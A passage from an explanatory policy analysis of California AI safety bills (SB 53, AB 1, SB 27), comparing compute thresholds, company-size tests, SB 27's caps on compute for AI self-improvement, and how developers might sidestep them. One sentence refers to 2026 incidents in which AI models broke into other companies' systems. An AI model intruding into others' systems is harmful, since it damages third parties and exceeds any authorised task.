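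| Retailer: $5 billion in revenue, $50 million of research, largest model 2×10^25 | Not covered | Basic duties | Not covered |
| Laboratory without revenue: $800 million of research, largest model 3×10^26 | Basic duties | Strongest duties | Not covered |
| Major developer: $20 billion in revenue, $5 billion of research, largest model 9×10^25 | Not covered | Strongest duties | Covered |

SB 53 does not cover the major developer and puts only lighter duties on the well-funded laboratory. If California lowered SB 53's line to 10^25 but kept the revenue test, the major developer would come under the strongest duties, but so would the retailer, whose revenue comes almost entirely from outside AI. AB 1 avoids both problems, but it relies on research spending, which is harder for outsiders to check than revenue because a company can often classify it as something else.

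### SB 27 and limits on AI research

State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is meant to slow AI development as well as make it more transparent. It would limit the share of computing power that the largest developers use to improve their own AI. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving laboratories and that the Office of Emergency Services would adjust the caps every quarter. White notes in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the legislative session starts in earnest on January 4, so neither bill is close to becoming law.

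Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, explain who the limits would apply to. A "very large frontier developer" must have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past twelve months, including computing and staff pay, and must have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. (Eli Lifland also co-wrote the 2024 forecast of post-training gains. The group supports the bill and has advised one of its sponsors.)

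From April 2027, the first limit would cap the percentage of a company's computing power that goes to frontier research, including training, experiments and AI agents. The second would impose a waiting period after each change to a frontier model's weights. During the wait, the company could train and test the model, offer it to customers and use it for safety and security work, but could not use it to speed up its own AI research. The bill currently leaves the percentage and the length of the waiting period blank.

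Unusually, the waiting period restarts whenever the weights change, however few operations the change takes. A short round of reinforcement learning that greatly improved the hypothetical model would restart it, even though the model's total compute would barely increase. Better prompts, new agent software and longer reasoning don't change the weights, so a company could add them to an older model and use the result for research immediately.

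Lifland and colleagues consider the 10^25 line the bill's weak point because companies could do their AI research with models below it, which are exempt from both limits. They think algorithms are probably improving fast enough for a new model below 10^25 to outperform the older, larger models that a waiting period of several months would allow. They want lawmakers to revise or remove the exemption.

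MIRI has estimated how fast the compute needed for a given ability is falling, and those estimates allow a rough check. The check assumes a six-month waiting period.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | A new model of 10^25 operations matches a six-month-old model of |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.7×10^25 |
| 20 times | 4.5×10^25 |
| 60 times | 7.7×10^25 |

A new model just below the line would need about nine months of progress at the middle rate, or seven at the fastest, to match an older model trained with 10^26 operations. The concern therefore seems right for waiting periods approaching a year, but doubtful for one of three months. These rates describe catching up with existing models, so the leading companies may find it harder to replace their own best models. The exemption is still hard to justify, because every company subject to the limits spends more than $1 billion a year on research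 and doesn't need protection from paperwork on smaller models.

The exemption also weakens the size test, because only spending on models above 10^25 counts towards the $1 billion. A company that moved enough research to smaller models could escape the limits altogether. Lifland and colleagues list other ways around the bill. Developers could choose whichever way of measuring operations makes their research share look smallest, and startups could do research with a large company's newest models and pass back what they learn. Independent checks of the companies' reports on computing power would not begin until October 2028, eighteen months after the cap.

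Some people will see such bills as a way for the largest companies to shut out competitors. Mowshowitz replies that the serious restrictions apply only to the leading laboratories and would put them at a disadvantage. This is true of SB 27's limits but less clearly true of AB 1, whose basic duties also apply to smaller firms.

### A margin or a correction

A safety margin lowers a threshold before new techniques make it too high, while a correction lowers it afterward. Lowering a threshold to the same number can be either, depending on D, the compute level at which models deserve oversight with today's techniques.

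| D | What a 10^25 threshold provides |
|---|---|
| 10^26 | A tenfold margin |
| 3×10^25 | A threefold margin |
| 10^25 | A correction with no margin |

The arguments for the lower line in California are mostly about correcting the threshold in response to capable models that already exist and incidents that have already happened. If 10^26 was the right line for the techniques of 2023, and reasoning training has since improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training, then 10^25 restores the original standard but leaves no safety margin for the next such technique. Better pre-training methods would make the right threshold for new models even lower.

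A margin of up to tenfold might remain if only models close to 10^26 are worrying. McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models were below 10^26 but not how far below, so it's unclear whether that margin exists. Exact training compute figures for the models behind the 2026 incidents would show how little compute is enough for a model to break into other companies' systems, at least with the software and reasoning time those models had.

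Any margin would also shrink before a new law took effect. If AB 1 passed in 2027, it might apply from January 2028. Epoch AI once guessed that algorithms and data together improve performance as much as a tenfold yearly increase in compute would. At that rate, a new model trained with 10^25 operations would by January 2028 perform like one trained with about 10^26 today, which is the current threshold. If the improvement were only threefold a year, lowering the threshold tenfold would still leave a margin of roughly three times.

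A wider margin would add little burden for the largest developers. A size test already excludes small firms, so the compute line only has to exclude models too weak to matter. Lowering it to 10^24 for companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research would cover more models but hardly any more companies. Registration and brief reports would be enough for most of the added models.

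A company-size test cannot provide a margin for models from smaller developers, though. If a technique that takes little compute makes a startup's model dangerous at 8×10^24 operations, neither December bill covers it, and a rule limited to large companies would miss it at any compute level. SB 53's drafters decided to wait on this problem. In the bill's findings, they acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and suggest that more legislation "may be needed at that time".
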